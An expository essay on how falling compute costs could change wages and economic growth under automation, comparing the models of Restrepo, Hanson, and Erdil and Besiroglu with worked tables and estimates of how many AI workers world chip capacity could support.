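A small made-up economy shows the difference. It has 100 workers and two kinds of work, easy and hard, each of which receives half of all spending. Every worker can do both. AI can too, but replacing one worker takes one unit of compute for the easy work and ten for the hard work. Output without AI is 100.

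| Compute | What people do | Output | Wage | Wages as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both kinds of work | 100 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 100 | Only hard work | 200 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,000 | Only hard work | 632 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 10,000 | Hard work, alongside AI | 3,479 | 3.2 | 9% |
| 100,000 | Hard work, alongside AI | 31,939 | 3.2 | 1% |

The first compute goes to the easy work, where each unit frees a whole worker, compared with a tenth of a worker in the hard work. By 100 units, all the workers have moved to the hard work. Further compute adds only to the easy work, so the hard work becomes scarce relative to the easy work and wages rise, while each extra unit of compute adds less and its price falls. At 1,000 units, a worker's wage is ten times the price of a unit of compute. From then on, it is worthwhile to use compute for the hard work as well.

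Until that point, people do all the hard work even though AI could have done it from the start, so growth is slower. Suppose compute doubles every year. Between 100 and 1,000 units, output grows by 41% a year and doubles every two years. Once AI does both kinds of work, output growth approaches 100% a year, and the doubling time approaches one year.

The transition is gradual. In Restrepo's general version, which has many skills, the wage for a skill can fall for a while as some of its tasks are automated, but it falls slowly enough for workers to move to tasks that need more compute to automate. The order by compute requirement holds only among tasks that the same workers can do. Across occupations, a task that needs a lot of compute may be automated first if the people who do it earn enough.

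Now suppose the same economy already has 10,000 units of compute, but no software for the hard work. Output is 2,000 and the wage is 10, because only people can do the hard work and it is in short supply. Then a developer works out how to automate it, with ten units of compute doing the work of one person. If firms adopt the software immediately, output rises by 74% to 3,479, but the wage falls by 68% to 3.2. The price of compute more than triples because compute now has a second use. Restrepo calls this kind of transition jagged. Each breakthrough causes a jump, and workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do earn a large premium until it can.

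The jump in output is a level effect, after which growth depends on compute again.

The real economy will probably have both kinds of transition at once, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) argue in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo. The costs reported for 2026 already suggest a mixture. In routine programming, where computation is cheap compared with a programmer's pay, the main limit is what agents can do reliably. On the NanoGPT speedrun, the limit was price, since agents made progress but cost more than people.

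### Why wages follow compute, and output too

Once AI does some of the same work as people, employers won't pay a worker much more than the price of the compute that would replace them. The wage can't stay far below that price either, because firms would hire people and use the freed compute elsewhere, which would push the wage back up. In the small economy, a worker saves ten units of compute, so the wage equals the price of ten units. In Restrepo's model, workers who can do several tasks specialise in the one that would take the most compute to automate.

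People then count as a fixed amount of extra compute. If every type of work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the total supply of compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Before automation, compute and labour multiply each other's value, so a fixed number of workers holds output back. Afterwards they simply add up. As Q grows, H becomes negligible, output grows at the same rate as compute, and the share of income that goes to wages approaches zero. Supplementary work left to people adds a further term, but a limited one, so it does not slow growth in the long run.

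By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing capacity rose from 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second between 1980 and 2007. That is growth of 29% a year, or a doubling every 2.7 years. If AI did all bottleneck work and compute kept growing at that rate, world output would also double every 2.7 years, which is close to the usual threshold for explosive growth.

Restrepo also shows that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they did not, some of them could set up a zone without AI, work as they had before, and earn their old wages. This argument assumes that compute and labour are the only scarce inputs. If AI firms bid up the price of land or energy, people in the zone could no longer afford to produce as they had before. Thompson and colleagues add that workers who already benefit from partial automation could still lose from full automation. Both points hold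 in the small economy, where the wage after the breakthrough is three times its original level but a third of what it was the day before.

How well people would live on such wages depends on the price of compute. *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* describes two familiar economic principles that imply opposite prices. Workers keep finding valuable new things to do as their numbers grow, which suggests that AI labour, and therefore chips, will stay expensive. But manufacturers make more of whatever sells at a high price, and their costs fall as they do so, which suggests that chips will become cheap. According to the essay, the price depends on whether new uses or new factories appear faster. If both keep growing quickly, the economy could grow by well over 100% a year, doubling in less than a year.

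People may also stop working before their wage falls to the cost of cheap compute. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) finds that people can stay cost-effective beside more capable AI, but only if the wage at which they are competitive is at least what they could get outside the job.

### Will compute keep growing?

Restrepo's model takes growth in compute as given and leaves out the decision to pay for it. Thompson and colleagues think this hides the most important part of the transition. Much of the past growth came from chips becoming cheaper, but for ordinary microprocessors the yearly improvement in performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. The specialised chips used for AI have done better, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to run into the same physical limits. If chips and algorithms both stopped improving, twice as much compute would cost twice as much.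 Firms might then stop adding compute while people were still cheaper at many tasks, and those tasks would never be automated.

Thompson and colleagues also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than computer vision at some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Twenty years of halving cuts a cost about a million-fold, so the systems for these tasks must start out extremely expensive compared with the wages they would save. They are most likely custom systems for small firms. If running costs fall fourfold a year, as they roughly have for language models, even costs that start at 1,000 times the wages saved would equal those wages in about five years.

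Inputs other than compute also have to grow. Thompson and colleagues note that rare minerals could hold back output even if AI could do every job, because neither labour nor compute can readily replace them.

### Can enough compute replace physical and social work?

Restrepo assumes that computers can do physical work by controlling machines, and he treats compute and energy as one bundle. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, doubts that these assumptions are adequate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many tasks that are hard for people, such as mathematics, are relatively easy for computers, while tasks that are easy for people, such as walking or handling objects, are very hard for computers. Bara therefore assigns physical tasks a much higher compute requirement than cognitive ones, and assigns at least one physical bottleneck an infinite requirement.

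The result changes when no amount of compute can automate some of the work. Suppose cognitive and physical work each account for half of all spending, and only people can do the physical work. Wages then stay at half of income however much compute there is. Output also grows more slowly than in Restrepo's economy. If compute grows by 22% a year, as in Bara's numerical example, and the number and productivity of workers stay fixed, output grows by about 10.5% a year and doubles every seven years, compared with 22% a year and a doubling every three and a half years in Restrepo's economy.

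A very large computing requirement delays automation but does not prevent it. In Bara's example, AI takes over physical work after 92 years, but this figure comes from a units error. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 operations per second, then uses the same number for a whole year, making the yearly total about 30 million times too low. With the correct total, physical work becomes automatable after about six years.

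But the example also has only half a million workers. With three billion full-time workers, and ignoring the cost of the robots, the wait is about 49 years if compute grows by 22% a year and 14 years if it doubles every year. Bara's case for a lasting human share of income therefore depends on some essential physical task being impossible to automate, or on compute levelling off. Moravec's paradox concerns how hard a task is, so it gives a good reason to expect physical work to be automated late, but it doesn't imply either condition.

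For social work, Restrepo argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of human touch. A patient might prefer an AI therapist that is always available and never gets tired, even if it costs too much to be practical. Thompson and colleagues reply that nobody watches sport just to see a ball move, so a machine cannot replace an athlete at any price. But they concede that this may not matter for growth, because AI only has to do enough kinds of work for output to keep expanding. The economy can grow fast with human athletes as long as that growth doesn't require ever more of them.

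Checking could be a more serious obstacle, because people check almost every kind of work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) contrast the cost of automating a task, which falls exponentially, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time. In Esposito and Zhang's equation, the cost of review, wv, remains even if compute is free. If every task needed six minutes of human review for each hour of work replaced, a fixed workforce could never produce more than ten times as much, however much compute it had. Restrepo assumes that AI needs no human supervision, so his result also requires that AI become good enough to check itself or that people accept unchecked work.

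### What the first affordable AI adds to output

Suppose AI can do tasks that make up 30% of all costs, all at the same cost ratio c. Suppose also that people keep spending 30% of their money on these tasks, however cheap they become. This is the Cobb–Douglas case from the bakery example.

While c is above 1, nobody uses the AI and output does not change. At exactly 1 it makes no difference who does the work. Once c is below 1, each 1% cut in the cost of these tasks saves 0.3% of total costs, and the economy can use the savings to produce about 0.3% more. Because the spending share stays at 30%, the next 1% cut has the same effect. Adding up these small steps gives a logarithm:

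ln(new output / old output) = s × ln(1 / c)

where s is the share of spending. Equivalently, output rises by a factor of (1/c)^s.

| Cost ratio | Work bought for the same money | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 1 | no change | none |
| 0.9 | 1.1 times | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 23% |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 100% |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 298% |

When AI costs 90% as much as human workers, it has taken over all the work it can do, which is nearly a third of the economy by cost. Output is only 3% higher, because replacing a $100 worker with a $90 machine saves $10. Each later halving of AI's cost raises output by another 23%, even if AI can do no new tasks. The first affordable AI can therefore put many people out of their old jobs while adding little to output, with most of the gain coming as the price falls further.

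The initial gain may be even smaller if scarce specialists have to build the AI. In Jackson and Kanik's model (*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, 2026), no one uses AI until its productivity passes a threshold. Beyond that, a 1% improvement in AI raises output by AI's share of spending, as in the formula, but that share starts at zero and grows only as engineers leave other useful jobs to build AI. In one numerical case, AI's share could eventually reach a third. Doubling AI's productivity from the threshold then raises output by 4%, compared with 26% if the share were a third from the start.

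The 30% example is simplified in two other ways. Real jobs differ in their cost ratios, so AI would take them over one by one, not all at once. And if other tasks are poor substitutes for the cheap ones, people spend a smaller share of their money on the cheap tasks as prices fall, so further price falls bring smaller gains.

### When people pay more for AI

Customers sometimes buy AI that costs more than a worker's wages for the same task, usually because the wage isn't the whole cost of using a person. Suppose a web shop loses $500 in sales for every hour offline. An engineer would take ten hours to repair it and charge $1,200, while an AI would take one hour and cost $3,000. The AI costs 2.5 times as much as the engineer, but with lost sales included, the engineer's repair costs $6,200 and the AI's $3,500.

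Customers pay for speed alone. When Anthropic introduced a faster mode for its Opus 4.6 model in early 2026, it charged up to six times the standard price for answers 2.5 times as fast, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. The model was no more capable in the faster mode. At launch, a million output tokens in fast mode cost $150 for all but the longest inputs. By November, Anthropic's *Fast mode* listed a price of $40 for the newer Opus 5.5, so the price of speed can fall quickly too.

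The same reasoning applies to scarce skills and work at odd hours. A clinic that can't find a specialist, or a small firm that needs a security expert at three in the morning, can't hire anyone at the average wage. Its alternatives to AI are a long wait, an emergency fee or no help at all. AI can therefore be worth using in such cases while it is still too expensive for the same work done at an ordinary pace during the day.

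## How the falling cost of AI raises the growth rate

In a model by Robin Hanson, which predates Restrepo's, investors decide how much compute to build, and economic growth depends largely on how fast computers get cheaper. Growth barely changes while machine workers cost more than people, so the length of that period affects when growth speeds up.

### How long AI stays too expensive

If an AI costs c times as much as a person, and its cost falls by a factor of f every year, the two costs are equal after

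t = ln c / ln f

years.

| Starting cost ratio | Cost falls tenfold a year | Cost falls threefold a year | Cost halves every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 2.1 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 | 2 years | 4.2 years | 13 years |
| 1,000 | 3 years | 6.3 years | 20 years |

The first two columns are consistent with recent falls in the price of language models, while the last uses a traditional rule of thumb for computer hardware. Because the formula uses logarithms, a large error in the starting cost shifts the date only a little if costs fall quickly. A tenfold error shifts it by one year in the first column and by almost seven in the last.

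A high starting ratio may also just mean that the AI arrived early. Developers can often reach a capability sooner by spending more computation on each answer. Partly for this reason, running frontier models gets 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, Gundlach and colleagues find, even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Suppose a developer could match human workers in 2030 at 100 times their cost, or in 2029 at 1,000 times. If costs fall tenfold a year, AI will cost the same as human workers in 2032 either way.

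Firms have to keep switching to new models to benefit from these falls. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the price of AI at constant quality falls by about 70% a year, or a little over threefold. Nearly all of this comes from new models, since developers rarely cut the price of existing ones. If costs fall threefold a year, a hospital that takes two years to approve each new model could end up paying nine times the going price for the same quality.

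Human checking slightly delays the date when AI breaks even with a person. If checking costs a quarter as much as having a person do the work, the cost of computation has to fall to three quarters of the human cost before AI breaks even. This adds about three months if the cost of computation falls by a factor of three each year.

### Why nobody buys machine workers at first

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), asked what happens to growth once machines can replace people at a competitive price. He had announced a first version of the analysis, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, in 1998. World output in his simplest model is

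Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including people's education. This is the Cobb–Douglas form again, with the exponents as weights. Hanson assumes that the three exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling labour, computers and other capital less than doubles output. This would be the case if production also needed land, whose supply is fixed.

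Labour is the sum of human workers H and machine workers U. People can consume output or turn it into new capital:

Y = C + K′ + P × (M′ + U′)

Here C is consumption, K′, M′ and U′ are the yearly additions to each kind of capital, and P is the price of a computer. An ordinary computer and a machine worker cost the same, and a machine worker can do any human job.

An investor who buys a machine gives up interest on the money and also loses value as newer machines get cheaper. If the interest rate is r and computer prices fall at a rate d, a machine bought at price P has to earn (r + d) × P a year to be worth buying. Suppose the interest rate is 5% and prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. A $100,000 machine must then earn about $40,000 a year. If a human worker earns $60,000 a year, a machine that does the same work is worth buying once it costs less than about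 $151,000. If prices halved only every eight years, investors would pay up to about $439,000, because the machine would lose value more slowly.

While computers are too expensive to replace workers, a computer earns more doing ordinary computing than doing a person's job. The economy therefore has many computers but no machine workers, even though machine workers are technically possible. As Trammell and Korinek point out in their restatement of the model, machines may be perfect substitutes for people from the start, in which case only a relative price has to change before they start doing people's jobs.

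Wages rise with output per person until investors start buying machine workers. Competition then ties wages to the income a machine must generate to justify its price, so wages halve every two years along with computer prices. Restrepo's result that workers as a group earn at least as much as before does not hold here, because inputs such as land are scarce too. People could still grow richer if they owned enough of the capital.

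### From 4.3% to 45%

When growth is steady, Hanson's model reduces to a single formula:

g = (a + h × n + m × d) / (1 − β − m)

Output grows at rate g, general technology improves at rate a, the human population grows at rate n, and computer prices fall at rate d. The exponents h and m are the weights on work done by people and by computers. Before machine workers are affordable, h is α and m is γ. Afterwards, h drops to zero and m becomes α + γ.

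Hanson chose exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for computers. He let general technology improve by 1% a year, population grow by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years. The formula then gives:

before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / 0.48 = 4.3%

after: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23 = 45%

The doubling time of world output drops from 16 years to 18 months. The growth rates here are continuous, so the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the rate, and a rate of 45% a year raises output by 57% over a full year.

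Growth rises for two reasons. Falling computer prices now affect inputs with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.02, which accounts for about nine tenths of the new growth. The denominator also shrinks from 0.48 to 0.23, because extra output can now buy extra workers, who produce more output. Population growth no longer matters, because investors can add as many machine workers as they want. In this example, the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months.

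The result depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. If all three exponents are 20% higher, and general technology improves more slowly so that growth still starts at 4.3%, output doubles in under six months after the change. The higher exponents leave a weight of only 0.076 for land and other fixed inputs, compared with 0.23 in the main case.

People may also want other people to provide some services, perhaps for the status of having a human waiter. Hanson represents this by letting the weight on human work fall from 0.25 to 0.05 instead of to zero. Output then grows at a continuous rate of 31% a year and doubles every 27 months. In this case wages rise with output because machines cannot compete for the remaining jobs.

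Hanson defended such large numbers by citing his own extrapolation from economic history. Its median prediction was that the world economy would shift around 2025 to a doubling time of one or two years. The world economy grew 3.4% in 2025, a rate that doubles output in 21 years. This counts against the extrapolation, but not against the growth model, which gives no date.

### The price level and the rate of decline

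Hanson's growth rate depends heavily on his assumption that computer prices halve every two years. The table varies this halving time and keeps his other numbers.

| Computer prices halve | Doubling time before | Continuous growth after | Growth over a full year | Doubling time after | Doubling time with some human-only jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every 2 years | 16 years | 45% | 57% | 18 months | 27 months |
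| every 4 years | 19 years | 25% | 28% | 2.8 years | 4.0 years |
| every 8 years | 21 years | 15% | 16% | 4.8 years | 6.5 years |
| never | 24 years | 4.3% | 4.4% | 16 years | 18 years |

If prices stop falling once machine workers are affordable, output still grows somewhat faster than before, because the workforce is no longer limited by human births. But growth is explosive only if prices halve every 3.7 years or faster.

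In this model, the level of computer prices determines when growth speeds up, and how fast they fall determines by how much. If machine workers start out ten times more expensive and prices halve every two years, growth speeds up nearly seven years later but reaches the same rate. Each halving of computer prices eventually raises output by about 3% before the speed-up and about 126% after it.

But the fall in cost has to apply to the whole machine worker. Trammell and Korinek consider a case in which technology keeps improving ordinary equipment but not the machines that replace people. With Hanson's numbers, growth would then rise only to about 7% a year, doubling output in a little over nine years, and wages would stagnate instead of falling. If half the cost of a machine worker fell with computer prices and the other half, perhaps for a robot body, stayed the same, output would double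 in about 2.6 years.

The cost of running language models has recently fallen by a factor of four each year. If that rate continued, output would double in about five months, according to Hanson's formula for machine workers. This is not a forecast, since algorithms may not keep improving at that pace for long. If the price of computation fell only as fast as chips improve, output would double in about 21 months.

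### When the price level sets the growth rate too

Price would matter differently if nothing like land held the economy back. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, study an economy in which output depends only on labour and capital, with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3. Technology does not improve and chips do not get cheaper. People save a share s of output and invest it in ordinary capital and in AI workers, each of whom needs hardware costing c dollars. Using United States figures for capital and the workforce, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30% a year if

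c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000 for each AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu also estimate the cost at about $15,000, based on chip prices at the time and a guess that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second. If it takes ten times as many, the cost is $150,000, growth in their model drops to about 6% a year, and the doubling time rises from 2.6 years to about 12.

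A lower price permanently raises the growth rate in this economy because labour and capital together have constant returns. Doubling both doubles output, so the economy can keep expanding at whatever rate its savings allow, and the same savings buy more workers when each one is cheaper. If the price keeps falling, growth keeps accelerating. In Hanson's economy, a cheaper machine raises growth only temporarily because returns diminish, so fast growth can last only if the price continues to fall.

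The two models therefore differ most when AI becomes affordable and then stops getting cheaper. Output doubles every 16 years in Hanson's model, but can double in under three in Erdil and Besiroglu's. Which is more accurate depends on how soon land, energy and materials become scarce as the economy grows. Constant returns may be a reasonable approximation for the first few doublings, but they are harder to defend once the economy is a thousand times larger.

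### Machines taking over one job after another

In the simplest model, machines become competitive at every job at the same time. In Hanson's second version, jobs differ in their human advantage, which is the number of computers needed to replace one person. Machines take over the jobs with the smallest human advantage first, just as they start with the lowest compute requirements in Restrepo's model, and they take over more jobs as computers get cheaper.

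Hanson gives an example in which machines go from doing 25% of jobs to 75%. He supposes that the human advantage over machines is three times as large at the 75% mark as at the 25% mark, so wages must triple relative to the cost of a computer before machines are worth using at the 75% mark. Meanwhile, people crowd into a third as many jobs, which cuts their wages relative to output per person by two-thirds. For wages to triple relative to the cost of a computer, output per person must therefore rise ninefold relative to that cost.

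This can happen in four years. If computer prices halve every two years, they fall to a quarter of their starting level in that time. If output per person grows by 22% a year, doubling every three and a half years, it rises 2.2-fold. Output per person therefore rises almost ninefold relative to the price of a computer. The number of computers per person rises about 27-fold over the same period.

Hanson's assumption that the advantage only triples makes the transition fast. His IEEE Spectrum article compares jobs done by humans to land and jobs done by machines to a rising sea. If much of the land is a flat plateau, a small rise in the water floods the whole plateau. He expected a plateau if the cheapest intelligent machines were copies of human brains, since these would have roughly human strengths and weaknesses.

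Present AI's abilities are much less even. The cost ratios reported for 2026 range from about 0.0025 on physics calculations to above 2.5 on a hard programming contest, a thousandfold difference even among technical tasks. If the human advantage rose a thousandfold between the two borders instead of threefold, the same transition would take about 15 years. It would take about 20 years if output per person grew by 5% a year (doubling every 14 years), a growth rate that is more likely when automation is slow.

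Growth changes more smoothly in this version. It is slower while machines are moving into jobs that need many more computers than the jobs before them, and faster when people are leaving their last few jobs. In a third version, Hanson separates hardware from software and education from raw labour. Growth still accelerates sharply, even though only hardware now falls rapidly in price.

### Learning by doing

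So far, technology and computer prices have changed at fixed rates, however much the economy produces. Hanson also tries the opposite assumption, that all improvement comes from experience. General technology rises with the total amount the world has ever produced, raised to a power φ, and computer prices fall with the total amount of computing so far, raised to a power ψ. Steady growth is then

g = h × n / (1 − β − φ − m / (1 − ψ))

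Hanson sets φ to 0.23 and ψ to 0.89, which reproduces the original 16-year doubling time. With these values, each doubling of computing experience cuts computer prices by 46%.

Small changes in the weight on human labour now have large effects on the doubling time. If machines take over a little human work and the weight falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. With fixed rates of improvement, the same change would cut it only to 14 years. If the weight falls to 0.24, the denominator is no longer positive and steady growth is impossible. Each increase in output then brings improvements that cause a larger increase, so growth keeps accelerating.

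I doubt that a real economy could be this close to the point where steady growth ends. Hanson's value of ψ assumes that computer prices fall only because people use more computers, but some of the fall presumably comes from science that would have advanced anyway. If ψ were 0.5 and the rest of the fall didn't depend on computer use, steady growth would last until machines had taken over nearly half of the role of human labour. But if φ stays at 0.23 and machines take over all human work, any learning in computer production is enough to end steady growth, so weaker learning mainly delays the acceleration.

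Trammell and Korinek's version has a similar threshold for the share of tasks done by machines. If technology improves in proportion to output and improvements do not get harder, growth accelerates without limit once machines do more than half of all tasks. The threshold rises to three quarters if each doubling of the technology level makes a further improvement of the same size four times as hard.

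### Wear, delays and the capital an economy starts with

Hanson assumes that machines never wear out and that investors can build them instantly. Neither assumption has much effect on his steady growth rate. If a quarter of all machines wore out every year, the $100,000 machine would have to earn about $65,000 a year instead of $40,000. Investors would wait for a lower price, which would delay machine workers by about 17 months if prices halve every two years. After that, output would still double every 18 months. A fixed construction delay also raises the cost of each machine by a constant factor, so it too would delay machine workers without changing the later growth rate.

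These assumptions matter more in Erdil and Besiroglu's economy, where growth depends directly on how much capital people can add by saving. If machines wore out at about 30% a year, people would have to save 40% of output instead of 20% to keep growth above 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years reduce growth only slightly, but a rough calculation with their model suggests a larger effect. If growth would otherwise be 30%, a one-year delay cuts it to about 24% and a two-year delay to about 20%, because each year's new machines come from the savings of an earlier, smaller economy. With continuous compounding, these delays lengthen the doubling time from 2.3 years to 2.9 and 3.5 years, respectively.

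Neither formula describes how the economy gets from slow growth to fast growth. Suppose ordinary capital, such as buildings and roads, is worth three years of output, and people invest a quarter of output in it. The stock then grows by only 8% a year. For it to grow at Hanson's rate of 45% a year, output would have to rise several-fold relative to capital, until capital was worth about half a year of output, or people would have to save much more. Hanson predicts high interest rates in a machine economy, which would encourage saving, but the adjustment would still take time.

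AI models lose their commercial value far faster than machines wear out. Zhang and colleagues studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. A leading model's share of revenue halves within about twelve weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% in a year, mostly because competitors release newer models. But the market has grown so much that the median model still on sale after a year earns only 8% less than before. These figures cover customers who can switch models easily, and they don't measure how fast the chips that run the models lose value.

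This rapid turnover means that the fall in AI prices has a cost, whereas in Hanson's model computers get cheaper without anyone paying for it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that $75 to $86 of every $100 invested in new model versions only replaces value that older ones have lost. If new models no longer earned back their cost in the few months before competitors caught up, developers would release fewer of them, and prices would fall more slowly.

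Growth also depends on who builds the machines. Hanson lets people convert any kind of output into machine workers, but in a model by Mookherjee and Ray, described by Trammell and Korinek, making robots takes labour of its own. If only people can supply that labour, robots raise output to a higher ceiling and growth then stops. Growth continues only if robots can do enough of this work themselves, which means that, when capital is plentiful, a robot assigned to making robots must produce more than one robot's worth of labour.

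### When demand moves the price

In Hanson's main model, computer prices fall at the same rate whether the world buys a thousand machine workers or a billion. The market in late 2026 does not behave this way. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said in November that customers were renewing leases on Hopper chips, which are several years old, at up to twice the original price, according to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's earnings call. Rents for its newer B300 chips had risen by more than 60% since their release, while the price of tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May.

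Kress argued that cheaper tokens had increased use so much that demand for chips rose. She has an obvious interest in saying so, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* soon described a sudden excess of supply. Both reports are consistent with chip prices that depend on how demand compares with recent construction. AI can get cheaper while chip rents rise if each token needs less chip time or sellers accept lower margins, but the rising rents slow the fall in price.

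Demand for computers would matter much more once machine workers were affordable, because the number of these workers has to double every ten months in Hanson's main case. Suppose each 10% rise in the number of computers pushes their price up by 2%, while technology alone would still halve the price every two years. The continuously compounded growth rate then falls from 45% to 32% a year, and output doubles every 26 months instead of 18. If the price rises by 5% instead of 2%, growth is 23% and output doubles about every three years.

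In the learning-by-doing version, demand lowers the price of computers instead of raising it, because manufacturers' costs fall as they produce more. Scarcity probably matters more in the first few years, when chip factories are full, and learning probably matters more later, after manufacturers have had time to expand. If so, growth would start below Hanson's 45% and might eventually exceed it.

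### How easily jobs substitute for one another

Hanson combines jobs in the Cobb–Douglas form, so having a few jobs that only humans can do lengthens the doubling time from 18 months to just 27. If jobs substitute for one another less easily than this form assumes, growth slows towards the growth rate of the work that machines cannot do.

Output could still rise by a very large amount before this happens. In an example from Erdil and Besiroglu, machines do nine tenths of all tasks in unlimited amounts, people do the other tenth, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Output rises 100-fold and then stops growing. If that took 15 years, growth would average 36% a year and output would double every 2.3 years. If it took 50 years, growth would average just under 10% a year and output would double about every seven and a half years.

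## How many AI workers chips, power and investment can support

In Hanson's main case, the number of machine workers doubles about every ten months. Real investors can add AI workers only as fast as manufacturers make chips and utilities supply the power to run them. At any moment, the largest possible AI workforce is

N = 4.2 × u × Q / q

where Q is the world's AI computing capacity, u is the share of it that does useful work, and q is the capacity that one worker-equivalent needs. The factor of 4.2 appears because an AI can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40.

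### Counting by brains

Q is usually measured in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines one as the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which performs about 2 × 10^15 simple operations a second. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chipmakers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the latest growth in capacity at 2.6-fold a year. At that pace, the total sold would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026, enough to perform about 10^23 operations a second.

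Estimates of q often start from the human brain, which has about 10^15 connections, each carrying roughly one signal a second. If a computer can do the job of each signal with one operation, matching a brain takes about 10^15 operations a second. If capturing the chemistry takes a thousand operations per signal, the figure is 10^18.

The table assumes every chip does useful work all the time (u = 1) and compares the result with the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers.

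| Operations a second per worker | AI workers, end of 2026 | Years to reach 3.5 billion, doubling every 7 months | Years, doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 420 million | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 10^16 | 42 million | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 10^17 | 4.2 million | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 10^18 | 420,000 | 7.6 | 9.8 |

The seven-month figure comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, which found that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The newer nine-month figure comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which found in October 2026 that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will soon grow at about the same rate, so nine months is now the better guide. Epoch AI sees signs of a further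 slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

In practice, u is well below 1 because chips rarely reach their rated speed and some of them are used for research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If a quarter of the capacity does useful work, every row of the table needs two more doublings, which take 14 or 18 months.

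### Counting by tokens

Another way to estimate the number of AI workers is to calculate how much text the chips can produce, which, unlike brain estimates, takes account of how today's AI works. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled the output if Nvidia's newest chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, all ran Kimi K2.6, a leading model that anyone may download. The output depends heavily on how much the model has to read before it writes. The last two columns of the table convert the results into the number of agents that could each write 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed Epoch AI thought users would accept.

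| Tokens read for each 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Agents running at once | Equivalent full-time workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million | 2.4 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million | 720 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million | 60 million |

Reading uses a lot of chip capacity because the chips have to process the text and then keep a record of it. To write each new token, the model fetches that record from memory again, which takes longer as the record grows. Office work tends to fall near the bottom of the table because an agent editing a large program or contract has to keep most of it in memory. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents mostly reread what they have already seen. Epoch AI's formula treats all the input as new for each request. Providers can avoid much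 of that processing by storing the record between requests, but this takes more memory.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents the available chips could run at the end of 2027. They calculated how many chips manufacturers could make from the high-speed memory due to ship between 2025 and 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. With the most capable models, the chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could supply the hours of 8 billion, more than twice the world's workforce.

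An estimate based on prices is much smaller. According to *Is a compute crunch coming?*, $300 buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, which is $60 or $12 per million. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes that a digital employee writes 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, so one would cost about $3,500 a month with Claude or $690 with Kimi. The essay puts the yearly revenue of the major AI providers at about $90 billion in early 2026, which would pay for 2 million employees at the higher price or 11 million at the lower one. Its own estimate, from three methods, is 6.8 million.

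### How many workers could one lab run?

In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) found that OpenAI had enough compute for tens of millions of digital workers, though only on a narrow set of tasks. They estimated that GPT-5 generated about 19 trillion tokens a day by combining two approaches, one of which started from ChatGPT's roughly 4 billion daily messages. Dividing that total by the number of tokens in a person's working day gives the number of workers, and the result is very sensitive to the tokens assumed per day. If a day's work takes a million tokens, 19 trillion is enough for 19 million workers. If an agent needs ten million because it retries and double-checks, 19 trillion is enough for only 1.9 million.

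The brain method gives a lower figure for OpenAI, which had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Half of them could run the equivalent of 7 million full-time workers if each worker needs 10^15 operations a second, but only 7,000 if each needs 10^18.

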